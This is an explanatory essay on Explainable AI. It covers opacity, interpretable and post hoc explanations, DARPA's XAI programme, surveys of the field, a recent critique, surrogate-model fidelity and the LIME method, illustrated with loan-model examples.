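# Explainable AI: its assumptions, its scope and its critics in computer science and philosophy

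## What Explainable AI is and what it takes for granted

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research programme that develops ways to make machine-learning systems and their outputs understandable to people. It usually deals with black boxes. Anyone can observe a black box's inputs and outputs, but the person concerned does not understand why it produces a given output. That person may be an engineer looking for a fault, a doctor treating a patient or an applicant turned down by a bank. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the goal as developing methods and tools that help such people see how a model behaves and why it produces its outputs.

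Explanation facilities date back to the expert systems of the 1970s. MYCIN, a prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could display which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Machine learning systems have no such rules to display. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller 2025) names papers from 2004 and 2012 as the first technical work on explainable AI. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on the subject from 2017 to 2021.

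### How training sets a model's parameters

One example, which the philosopher Zednik (2019) also uses in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, is a bank's loan-risk model. A bank teller enters an applicant's income, age and home address, and the model estimates the bank's risk in lending to that applicant. These entries are the input features, and the estimate is the output. The model uses a formula to calculate the output from the input features. The numbers in the formula that training can adjust are the model's parameters.

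*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) built such models from about 10,000 real applications for home-equity credit, which the credit-scoring company FICO had released for a competition. Each record holds 23 features, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts, and a label, which is 1 if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years of opening the account and 0 if not. The simplest standard model for this kind of data is logistic regression. The computer multiplies each feature by its own parameter, called a weight, adds the products and a constant to get z, and turns z into a probability between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−z).

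Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from arbitrary values and measures how wrong the resulting probabilities are. For a borrower with label y and predicted probability r, the usual penalty is −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r). If the borrower defaulted, the penalty is about 0.11 for a predicted risk of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a predicted risk of 0.1. An optimisation procedure averages the penalties over all the past borrowers, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this until the average stops falling. The developers then test the model on applications kept out of the training data, because a formula can fit old cases well and new ones badly.

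Developers choose the kind of formula, the data and the procedure, and the procedure sets the values in the formula. Zednik attributes the characteristic opacity of machine learning to this division of labour. Because developers didn't choose the values themselves, they may not know what each one contributes.

A developer who has a neural network's whole formula can recompute its output exactly and still be unable to tell an applicant why the network produced it. The features pass through several layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and then transforms the result, for instance by replacing any negative sum with zero. Suppose the developer finds that the weight connecting income to a unit in the first layer is −0.4. She can't tell from this whether a higher income lowers the applicant's risk. The next layer may give that unit a negative weight, in which case a higher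 income raises the risk. Or the unit may be at zero for this applicant but not for the next one, whose age and address are different.

Size makes this worse. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) compare the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3 with an estimate that people can follow about seven rules at once. They add that a language model's future behaviour remains hard to assess even when its weights are published. But size is only part of the problem. Zednik points out that many networks come to represent abstract properties of their data that do not correspond to individual parameters, so even someone who read every weight would not find those properties listed. A single weight can also mislead in a small linear model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives the example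 of a model of flu risk, where the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Developers can avoid the black box by using an inherently interpretable model, which is built so that people can follow how it works. Alternatively, they can train whatever model performs best and then produce a post hoc explanation, which describes the model without changing it.

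Chen and colleagues avoided building an opaque model. They sorted the 23 features into ten groups, gave each group a small scoring table, and combined the ten scores in a weighted sum. Anyone can do the arithmetic. One feature is a risk rating from an outside source, where a lower rating means higher risk. An applicant rated 33 falls below all four of the model's thresholds (64, 71, 76 and 81) and gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 points, minus 1.094 points deducted for everyone with a rating, for a total of 1.799. An applicant rated 78 falls below only the last threshold and gets a total of −0.326. Chen and colleagues also constrained the points so that a worse rating can never lower the estimated risk, which an ordinary neural network does not guarantee.

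Their model was about as accurate as the best of the neural networks they tried. It classified 73.8 per cent of held-out applications correctly, against 73.1 per cent for the network, a difference well within the variation between test sets. The result is good evidence about credit data, where the features are few and already have names, but it does not apply to everything. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, concede that nobody knows how to build a large language model in this form. A simple type of formula also does not guarantee interpretability by itself. Lipton observes that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

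There are many kinds of post hoc explanation. Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the features that would have changed the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote one in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Chen and colleagues distrust post hoc explanations in general, and give the example of two notices that a credit agency might send to the same customer. In one, the agency praises her for using little of her available credit. In the other, it warns that having fewer than five open accounts makes her look risky. They call the two notices seemingly contradictory, which is a little strong, since a person can hold five cards and hardly use them. Their better point is that the customer cannot work out from the notices how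 much each factor counts towards her score relative to the other.

Explanations can be global or local. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs, and a local explanation describes what led to one output. Developers and regulators mostly want global explanations, while a refused applicant wants a local one. An interpretable model can supply both, because the table that covers everyone also gives the sum for one person. Post hoc methods often supply only local explanations, which can be true and still leave out the calculation. For example, Chen and colleagues' software can show an applicant that the model predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose accounts had an average age under 48 months. They call this a summary because it reports a pattern in the model's predictions, not the steps that led to the applicant's own prediction.

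### Rival uses of the same words

Writers use "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" inconsistently. Lipton found in 2016 that papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors still separate interpretability from explainability while others treat them as one. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that in 10 of 15 interviews, people in industry and academia described interpretability as understanding the model itself, including its internals. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly use "interpretability" for how a model arrives at an output and "explainability" for why it gave that output, but note that the US standards institute NIST uses the two words the other way round.

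"Transparency" is also used inconsistently. In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) it concerns how a model works internally, whereas *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats it as a property of the whole system and its governance. According to *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023), even "ante hoc", the common label for the alternative to post hoc explanation, is used in shifting senses.

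In what follows, "interpretable" describes only models that people can follow because developers built them that way. "Explainability" is broader, because a system is explainable to the extent that someone can give a person reasons for its outputs, by any method. "Transparency" means the opposite of opacity.

### Opacity is relative to a person and a time

The most influential definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008, usually cited by philosophers as 2009, its print date) calls a process epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at time t if and only if X does not know, at t, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X when knowing all of them is "impossible, given the nature of X".

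On this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time. A loan model may be opaque to the applicant but clear to the bank's engineer. It may also be opaque to the engineer until she analyses it, even though its parameters stay the same. Müller gives the example of a refused credit card, where the bank says only that "the system has decided", although its staff could find out the reasons if they wished. He calls this shallow opacity. He speaks of standard opacity when the analysts themselves do not know what the system does, and of deep opacity when they could not possibly find out. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, suggests that when people say "opaque" without saying to whom, we take it to mean opaque to a human being, or a scientist, of average ability.

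The impossibility in essential opacity is practical, not logical. Humphreys argues that simulations run too fast and are too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand "in practice". He also grants that if mathematicians found an exact solution to a model that now needs brute computation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear, which could not happen if the impossibility were logical. Zednik reads him the same way and ties the limit to a person's time, money and computing power. This matters for XAI because, if the limit lies in resources, a technique that helps people use their resources better can push it back, even if some systems stay opaque whatever techniques people try.

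The main weakness of the definition is the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". Humphreys says only that what counts as such an element depends on the kind of process. Beisbart replies with a dilemma. If we divide a simulation into a few large steps, scientists know those steps well enough, so the simulation is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant, so the simulation is again not opaque. Humphreys cannot escape the dilemma by letting the agent's interests determine which elements are relevant, because every process would then be clear to anyone who did not care about it.

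Durán and Formanek, two philosophers of simulation, had already proposed a revised definition in 2018. They call a process opaque to a person who lacks access to the steps of its justification and cannot survey them all. Beisbart takes this to mean that nobody can check the computation by hand. This definition suits simulations better than loan decisions. A clerk could check every multiplication in a small network, confirm that the computer had made no mistake, and still be unable to tell an applicant why she was refused a loan. Beisbart's own definition is closer to the applicant's concern. It calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Zednik keeps Humphreys' wording and counts as relevant the elements that a given person can cite to explain the system's behaviour. From here on, "opacity" means a person's lack of knowledge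 of those elements.

### Three assumptions

Anyone who tries to explain a black box makes assumptions that the literature rarely states. The three below are reconstructed from the programme's methods and aims. No author in the field presents them as a list, and many researchers would reject at least one. Any one of them could be false even if the other two were true.

The *reduction assumption* is that a complex model can be made simple enough for a person to understand without losing what matters. A bank relies on it when it gives an applicant four reasons for an output computed from thousands of weights. People who build interpretable models do not need the assumption in this form, because they do not use a second, simpler account to explain the model. They assume instead that a model simple enough to understand will perform well enough. Formal results on how closely a simple model can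 match a complex one are relevant to the reduction assumption, as are experiments that compare explanations with what a model is known to compute. The philosophical question of whether an account that is false in its details can still explain is also relevant.

According to the *relevance assumption*, what needs explaining lies in identifiable elements of the algorithm, such as input features or internal states. Lipton retells a case that challenges this. A model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, because fewer of them had died in the data. They had received more aggressive treatment. A feature attribution showing that asthma lowers the risk would have described the model accurately but left out the treatment, which is the fact a doctor most needs. (An attribution that looks absurd may still prompt the doctor to ask why.) FICO's data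 have a similar gap. The applicants came from a group already screened as likely to default, by a rule that FICO did not publish, and no scores for the 23 features will reveal that rule. The evidence on this assumption includes conceptual work by philosophers and social scientists on which elements explain a system and to whom, experiments on explanation methods, and studies of the laws and institutions around a decision.

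The last assumption is the *benefit assumption*, that explanations improve people's understanding, trust and decisions. Only experiments with people can test it directly, though legal studies can show whether an explanation enables someone to contest a decision. Machine-learning researchers seldom run experiments with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 77 per cent proposed a new method, 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11 per cent included a user study. The language model they used to read the papers agreed with them on 88 per cent of the 25 answers they checked by hand, so the small percentages are rough, but errors of that size cannot explain the gap between 77 and 11 per cent. The researchers left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user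 studies are more common.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in their own projects. About three quarters said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Yet 44 per cent said a main difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and only 12 per cent had run a user study.

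## The aims stated by DARPA and by Adadi and Berrada's survey

Before it had chosen any research teams, DARPA was already planning to test explanations on people. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) names the programme's target as the end user, who depends on a system's recommendations or actions and has to decide what to do about them. In *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, Adadi and Berrada (2018) surveyed the literature that had developed around similar aims. These authors rely on the reduction, relevance and benefit assumptions without setting out to defend them, and in places they hedge them.

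### What DARPA wanted the user to know

Gunning gives the user six questions to put to a system: why it acted as it did, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when she can trust it, and how she can correct an error. A second diagram shows the same user once the programme has succeeded, with an answer in place of each question, such as "I know when to trust you". The last answer doesn't match its question, because the user asked how to correct an error and now knows why the system erred, which may or may not help her to correct it. Gunning seems to have seen the difficulty, since he writes "perhaps" beside correction in his list of aims and gives it only extra credit in the evaluation.

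Some of these questions can be answered without explaining the model. The user could learn a good deal about when the system fails from a table of past error rates for different kinds of case, which could be compiled without looking inside the model. Gunning's diagram, though, keeps the training data and the task the same and changes the learning process, which now produces an explainable model with an interface. Gunning is relying on the relevance assumption here, because he expects the user to get whatever she lacks from the model.

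He states the benefit assumption as a premise, not a finding, when he writes that XAI "will be essential if users are to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of systems. The word "appropriately" implies that an explanation can succeed by making a user trust a bad system less.

The programme had three parts: explainable models, explanation interfaces and the psychology of explanation. Gunning expected eight to twelve teams to work on the first two together, each with a specialist in machine learning and another in human-computer interaction. Each team would cost roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. He expected one team to take on the psychology, so most of the money went to making explanations. The psychology team would summarise existing theories of explanation and turn them into a computational model that could predict which explanations work.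 Its final report on the theories was due after twelve months, so the other teams had to spend their first year building without it.

Bidders could choose between two kinds of test problem. In data analytics, an analyst searches large amounts of video, images and text for items of interest. The system recommends some items and explains why it picked them, and the analyst decides which to pursue and which are false alarms. In autonomy, an operator sends a simulated drone on missions. Afterwards the system explains what the drone did, and the operator decides which tasks to give it next time. Gunning asked for explanations of the drone's high-level decisions and ruled out explanations of low-level motor control because they would be of no use to the operator. This qualifies the relevance assumption, since which parts of the system are worth explaining depends on the user's job.

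### The chart of accuracy against explainability

The best-known slide plots prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. Deep learning is high on accuracy and low on explainability, decision trees are the reverse, and other techniques lie between them. The explainability axis is labelled "notional" and has no units. Gunning was illustrating a belief about these techniques and had not measured them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later disputed that such a trade-off exists in general, and it did not appear in Chen and colleagues' lending model.

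Gunning's aim was to push techniques towards explainability "while maintaining a high level of learning performance". He proposed three routes:

- *Deep explanation* changes how a neural network trains, so that it learns features that people can recognise.
- *Interpretable models* have a more structured or causal form from the start.
- *Model induction* treats any model as a black box and infers an explainable model from its behaviour.

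Only model induction needs the reduction assumption in full, because people read a simple surrogate model while the complex model makes the decisions. Deep explanation needs the relevance assumption, since it helps only if the features people can recognise account for the output. A team building interpretable models instead had to reach a level of accuracy that the chart appeared to show was out of reach for such models. Funding all three approaches made DARPA less dependent on any one of them, so a critic who shows that surrogate models mislead has refuted only model induction.

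Gunning's evaluation plan would test the assumption that explanations benefit users. He writes that an explanation may contribute to the user's performance "positively or negatively". The evaluator would collect users' ratings of how clear and useful the explanations were, test whether users could predict what the system would do, and measure whether their decisions improved and whether they trusted the system when they should. None of these measures directly checks whether an explanation is true of the model. The prediction test comes closest, because a user who has learned falsehoods about a system should predict it badly. But a user might predict the system well from having watched it, and a false but pleasing explanation could still raise the ratings. In Gunning's framework, an explanation "justifies" a recommendation to the user, and people can justify a decision with reasons that had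 no part in producing it.

Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, describe the work after its first year. The three parts are the same, and they still want users to trust systems "appropriately". But they describe the evaluations as assessing how well explanations "improve user understanding, user trust, and user task performance", and no longer mention the possibility of a negative effect. The change may mean nothing, since an abstract has little room for caveats, but a reader who knew only this version would think explanations were already known to help.

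### How Adadi and Berrada surveyed the field

Adadi and Berrada searched six databases, including Scopus, IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar, and added preprints. They searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of papers from 2004 to 2018 for words such as "interpretable", "explainable", "transparency" and "black box", combined with terms for artificial intelligence or for particular algorithms. They then followed the references and citations of the papers they had found. This gave them 381 papers, and they chose to discuss those that were cited often or covered a topic well, so their survey describes prominent work rather than a random sample of the field. They remark that ideas from social science are hardly visible in this literature. That is probably true, but their search terms came from computer science and so were likely to find mostly work by computer scientists.

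Adadi and Berrada give four reasons for wanting explanations, which they admit overlap. The first is to *justify* an outcome, especially an unexpected one, to someone who may challenge it. The second is to *control* a system by finding its flaws before they do harm. The third is to *improve* the system, since a developer who knows why a model gave an output has a better idea of how to change it. The fourth is to *discover* something. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, and whose strategies people would like to learn.

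Each reason calls for a different kind of explanation. In Adadi and Berrada's account, justifying an outcome means giving reasons for it, which need not include a description of the system's inner workings. A bank might justify refusing a loan by citing its lending policy, which is not written in the model's weights. Discovery requires even more than a correct account of the model, because the scientist wants to learn about the world and the model may be wrong about it. Yet nearly all the methods Adadi and Berrada classify describe the model.

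The classification uses three distinctions. Two of them separate interpretable models from post hoc explanations, and global from local explanations. The third is between *model-specific* methods, which work for one type of model, and *model-agnostic* methods, which work for any type because they do not depend on how the model is built. Most of the papers belonged to the model-agnostic kind, which Adadi and Berrada sort into four groups. Applied to the loan model, they would give a bank or an applicant the following:

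| Group | Example of a technique | What it would show about a loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Visualisation | Partial dependence plot | The average predicted risk at each level of income |
| Knowledge extraction | Rule extraction | If-then rules that approximate the network's decisions |
| Influence methods | Sensitivity analysis | How far the output moves when income changes a little |
| Example-based explanation | Prototypes | Past applicants who are typical of the data |

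The groups overlap. Adadi and Berrada put surrogate models under visualisation, and model distillation under knowledge extraction, but in both cases a developer trains a simple model to reproduce the outputs of a complex one.

Adadi and Berrada warn that no theory guarantees that a simple surrogate represents the complex model, and that explanations relying on surrogates are less accurate as a result. They also doubt that people can grasp a whole model once it has more than a few parameters, so they expect most explanations to be local. They keep the reduction assumption as a working hope, and draw some support for it from research which found that when people explain things to each other, they usually name one or two causes and leave out the rest. Short explanations are therefore natural, but they can still be wrong, because a person who picks two causes out of twenty has to pick the right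 two. A method that returns the two highest scores picks them by a rule that may have nothing to do with what the person asking needed to know.

Adadi and Berrada state the benefit assumption in their abstract, where they call XAI the "sine qua non for AI to continue making steady progress without disruption". Later they discuss a self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona, and claim that only an explainable system could clear up what happened and prevent it from happening again. But the news report they cite already included an account, from anonymous sources, that the software had detected an object ahead and treated it like a plastic bag or a tumbleweed. If that account is right, people could learn a good deal about the crash without an explainable system.

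Elsewhere Adadi and Berrada are more careful. They report a doubt from Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, who observed that people are poor at explaining their own decisions and suggested judging a system by its outputs over time. They accept that explanations cost money and are not always necessary. In their view, how much explanation a system needs depends on how opaque it is and how much harm its mistakes can do. An advertising system needs little, because a badly chosen advertisement does no great harm, while a diagnostic system needs a lot. They also cite an experiment in which people could better predict the outputs of a transparent model with few inputs, but showed no significant difference in trust or in their own errors. This result is a reason to consider the parts of the benefit assumption separately, since an explanation can improve understanding without improving decisions.

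### How few papers tested their explanations

Adadi and Berrada fault an earlier survey by Guidotti and colleagues for concentrating on how methods work and neglecting evaluation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a later review, reports that only 5 per cent of the 381 papers Adadi and Berrada analysed, or about 19, evaluated their explanations quantitatively. It also cites Nunes and Jannach, who found that 21 per cent of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 contained any evaluation beyond toy examples.

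The review itself gives a much higher figure for papers from 2014 to 2020: about 58 per cent included a quantitative evaluation, while 33 per cent offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few explanations that looked sensible. The share with quantitative tests rose only slightly over those years, so growth can't explain most of the gap between 5 and 58 per cent. The surveys must have collected different papers or counted different things as evaluation. An evaluation also need not involve people. Adadi and Berrada adopt a scheme with three levels, in which experts use the explanation in their real work, lay people use it in a simplified task, or researchers compute a score without human participants. Most of the papers with quantitative tests assessed one or two of the twelve properties of an explanation that the review distinguishes.

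Tests with people are much rarer. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a search for XAI papers that mentioned terms such as human subjects or user experiments. Of the 237 relevant papers, 54 per cent contained an evaluation with people. These made up 0.7 per cent of all XAI papers. The search would have missed any study that tested people without using one of the search terms, so 0.7 per cent is probably a low estimate. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a higher share of papers with user studies at three leading conferences, but it was still only 11 per cent.

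Counts like these show what researchers do, but not whether the methods work, because an untested method may be sound and a published test may be badly designed. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that about 74 per cent of the explainability papers benchmarked existing methods, but a method can score higher than others on a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Questionnaires are also limited, because they show only what practitioners believe. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 people and left nine out of the main results because they had used only interpretable models and had no experience of post hoc methods. The other 34 were mostly satisfied, but few of them had tested whether the explanations helped anyone else.

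### The call to move beyond XAI

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, think that the field should stop explaining black boxes to end users. The paper has almost fifty authors from universities and companies, including computer scientists and philosophers. They criticise only post hoc explanations of complex models, not interpretable models. They take users' trust to be the field's main goal and attribute that goal to DARPA. This is a narrow reading of DARPA's programme, which also measured users' understanding and performance and planned for some of its teams to build interpretable models.

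Afroogh and colleagues' case against the reduction assumption starts from a conflict between accuracy and brevity. An accurate account of what a network computes is too complicated for most users, and shortening it enough for them to follow leaves out so much that it misleads them. They then try to turn this conflict into a proof. If a simpler model, M2, fails to match the black box it explains, M1, completely and faithfully, the relation between the two is itself opaque, and someone needs a third model, M3, to explain it. If M3 also falls short, it needs an M4, and so on without end. If M3 succeeds, or if M2 had matched M1, then M1 is interpretable after all and nobody needed a second model. They conclude that XAI either requires an endless series of models or is unnecessary, and they compare this to Russell's paradox in set theory.

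The proof does not work. In Russell's paradox, assuming that a set contains itself implies that it doesn't, and assuming that it doesn't implies that it does. Here the assumption that M2 is incomplete never implies that it is complete. The regress depends on the claim that a partial explanation always needs another model to explain it, but a developer can measure how often M2 agrees with M1 by running both on the same cases. Afroogh and colleagues are right that agreement in outputs does not prove that the two models work in the same way, but this is a known limit on one explanation and doesn't require an infinite series of them. Self-abolition is not a paradox either. An explanation is meant to leave a person able to understand the model, and Afroogh and colleagues' own glossary says that a model may be a black box "temporarily" and that opacity depends on the person.

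The remaining conflict is informal and has to be settled by evidence. A short account may leave out only what the user did not need. Afroogh and colleagues cite experiments in which some attribution methods produced similar pictures before and after researchers scrambled the network's parameters, which is a much more serious problem than brevity.

They are more persuasive on relevance. Their main point is that an explanation of a model describes the model, but people tend to read it as describing the world. In one of their examples, a bank records a feature that equals a borrower's true riskiness plus an amount that depends only on her age, and age has no bearing on default. A good model will subtract the age amount to recover the riskiness. A feature attribution will then correctly give age a high score, because the model uses it, but a loan officer who takes the score to mean that age affects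 default will be wrong. Statisticians call a feature like age in this example a suppressor variable. In another example, a radiologist has found a lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to order a biopsy. A map of the pixels that influenced the model's output highlights the lesion, which she had already seen, but doesn't show whether it is dangerous.

Both examples show that the elements of the algorithm were not what the user needed, even if the explanation was true. This is a direct objection to the relevance assumption.

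Afroogh and colleagues cite experiments with users against the benefit assumption. In one, explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In another, people trusted placebo explanations with no useful content about as much as real ones. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they received biased advice together with explanations. This shows that the explanations did not stop the advice from misleading the clinicians, but not that the explanations did harm, because bad advice lowers accuracy by itself. Afroogh and colleagues also object that explanations sometimes lower trust, though they concede that this is a success when the system deserves less trust, which agrees with Gunning's standard of appropriate trust.

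Afroogh and colleagues attribute five false assumptions to the field, and the founding texts support some of these attributions better than others. DARPA did expect explanations to help users trust a system to the right degree. The claim that explanations are always necessary or beneficial for trust is harder to find, given what Adadi and Berrada say about advertising. Afroogh and colleagues also accuse XAI researchers of assuming that AI systems can form reliable knowledge without continuing feedback from experts. It is hard to see who in DARPA's programme held that view, since the programme required specialists in human-computer interaction on each development team and tested the results on users.

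They propose replacing explanations for end users with what they call Interactive AI, in which experts in each field test a system's outputs, certify it and keep checking it in use. They point out that patients take paracetamol because clinical trials have shown that it works, although scientists still don't fully understand how. Norvig had suggested something similar, but without the institutions. The proposal also calls for research on when an AI system's output counts as knowledge, and for systems that reach different groups of users through professionals those users already trust. They would keep the existing methods, under the name "model-centered interpretability", for developers who use them to find faults. They therefore reject the benefit assumption for the people DARPA had in mind but largely keep it for engineers.

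The comparison with medicine suits a doctor deciding whether to use a diagnostic system, but it suits an applicant refused by a bank less well, because a certificate that the bank's model is accurate on average does not show whether it was wrong about her. Testing can also miss faults that inspection would catch. Afroogh and colleagues mention a model for predicting sepsis that turned out to detect patterns in the hospital's workflow rather than the disease. Such a model could pass every test in a hospital with the same workflow and then fail in another. They acknowledge other difficulties: experts have biases and disagree, reviews take time, and powerful interests could capture the panels that issue the certificates.

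## Replacing a complex model with a simpler one: definitions, an example and limits

Afroogh and colleagues object that an account short enough for users to follow leaves out so much that it misleads them. To judge this objection, we need to know what the short account must match and how closely. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) formalize the task by dividing it into four problems.

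Let b be the black box. It takes a record x, such as one loan application, and returns an output b(x). Let D be a data set of records with their true labels, and let f be the explanation method.

| Problem | Given | To find | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | b, D | A predictor f(b, D) = c_g that mimics b and that people can follow as a whole, with explanations E = ε_g(c_g) | A short rule list that reproduces the bank's decisions |
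| Outcome explanation | b, D, x | A predictor f(b, D) = c_l that mimics b, with an explanation e = ε_l(b, c_l, x) of the output for x | The reasons for one refusal |
| Inspection | b, D | A picture or text f(b, D) = v that helps people understand how b behaves | A plot of predicted risk against income |
| Transparent box design | D | A predictor L(D) = c that people can follow without a second model | Chen and colleagues' scoring tables |

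The symbol ε stands for the step that turns a predictor into something a person can read, such as the text of its rules. L is a training procedure that produces only readable models. The survey's closing summary lists 23 papers under model explanation, 13 under inspection, 12 under transparent design and only 7 under outcome explanation, which is the kind a refused applicant wants.

The word "mimic" brings the reduction assumption into these definitions. A surrogate has to mimic b and people have to understand it, but the definitions set no minimum for either. If the standard of mimicry is low enough, "approve everyone" is a solution for any bank that rarely refuses a loan, but if the standard is strict, there may be no solution. Guidotti and colleagues define problems without claiming that each can always be solved, so it is up to the person proposing a method to report how closely the surrogate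 mimics b.

They also point out that all the methods they reviewed assume the researcher knows every feature the black box uses. A bank might link each application to an outside database. If a missed payment in that database decides the case, no rule about the answers on the application form will reproduce the bank's decisions exactly.

### Accuracy, fidelity and ease of understanding

Accuracy is the share of records for which a predictor gives the true label. Fidelity is the share for which a surrogate gives the same output as the black box, whether or not that output is true. Suppose a bank's yes/no model classifies 90 per cent of borrowers correctly, and a surrogate matches the model's output for 90 per cent of them. If the surrogate differs from the model only where the model is wrong, it classifies every borrower correctly. If it differs only where the model is right, it classifies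 80 per cent correctly. The bank would make better lending decisions with the more accurate surrogate, but both describe the bank's model equally well, since each differs from it on one borrower in ten.

A fidelity figure also depends on which records the researcher uses. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to the 2018 survey, describes fidelity as a comparison on the records that trained the surrogate. Surrogates, like other models, can fit their training records better than new ones, so such a figure may be too high.

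Guidotti and colleagues call an explanation an "interface" between people and a decision maker, which has to be both comprehensible and an accurate proxy for the decision maker. Fidelity measures the proxy's accuracy, but the field had no comparable measure of comprehension. Researchers usually estimated an explanation's complexity from its size: the depth of a decision tree, the number of rules, the number of conditions in a rule, or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. Guidotti and colleagues call this a rough approximation. They also found that none of the works they reviewed included real experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation, even though an explanation's suitability can depend on the time available. Someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simpler explanation than a loan officer who has more time.

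Bodria and colleagues later defined complexity as the effort a user needs to comprehend an explanation, which may vary with the user's background and available time. This definition is closer to what matters to users, but researchers have to test people to measure it because they can't determine it from the model alone.

### A loan model with three features

Suppose a bank approves an applicant if she has a high income and low debt, or if she has a guarantor. A simpler surrogate approves her only if she has a guarantor. These three conditions give only eight kinds of applicant, so we can check every one.

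| High income | Low debt | Guarantor | Bank's model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | **approve** | **refuse** |
| no | no | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve |

The surrogate agrees with the model on seven of the eight combinations, a fidelity of 87.5 per cent, but it is wrong about every applicant with a high income, low debt and no guarantor. If 40 per cent of the bank's applicants are like this, fidelity falls to 60 per cent, although neither rule has changed. If the other 60 per cent are spread evenly over the remaining seven combinations, a surrogate that approves everyone scores about 74 per cent, because it errs only on the three combinations that the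 model refuses. A bank that chose its explanation by fidelity alone would therefore choose "we approve everyone" over the rule about guarantors.

A single percentage also does not show whom the errors affect. Someone with a good income and little debt who reads the surrogate will think she needs a guarantor, and may not apply.

A surrogate is unnecessary here because the exact rule is short. The rule can be written in several forms. As written above, it has two rules and three conditions. As a decision tree, it has three tests and four end points. As a points system, it gives two points for a guarantor, one for a high income and one for low debt, and approves anyone with at least two. All three forms make the same decisions, so the number of rules, end points or weights depends as much on how the model is written as on the model itself. Guidotti and colleagues make a similar point about trees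 and rules, and add that judging which of two equivalent forms is more complex can be very subjective.

### How LIME fits a local surrogate

The surrogate above fails because it has to cover everyone with one condition. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a surrogate only to cases that resemble the one at hand. Their method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The software makes many altered copies of a record x, obtains the black box's output for each copy, and looks for a readable model g that minimises

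L(b, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

L is the local error and Ω (omega) is a penalty for complexity. For linear explanations, the local error is

L(b, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (b(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over the altered copies z. For each copy, z′ is a string of ones and zeros that records which parts of x the copy keeps. Each zero marks a word that the software has deleted from a text or a patch that it has greyed out in an image. The weight π_x(z) equals exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the copy and the original, so errors on distant copies count for less. A smaller width σ makes the weight fall faster with distance. For text, the penalty is zero for an explanation with at most K words and infinite for a longer one, which limits what the user sees to K words.

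Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one prediction consisted largely of words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The developers could see that the classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the data set, and that its test score did not show how well it would work on other texts. To learn this, they needed only the listed words to be ones that really affected the output, not a complete account of the classifier.

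Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two ways LIME can fail. First, the parts of the input that the software switches on and off may be unable to explain the prediction. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no choice of patches will explain the label, because the colour is in all of them. Second, the model may be too nonlinear near the record for any short linear formula to approximate it. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

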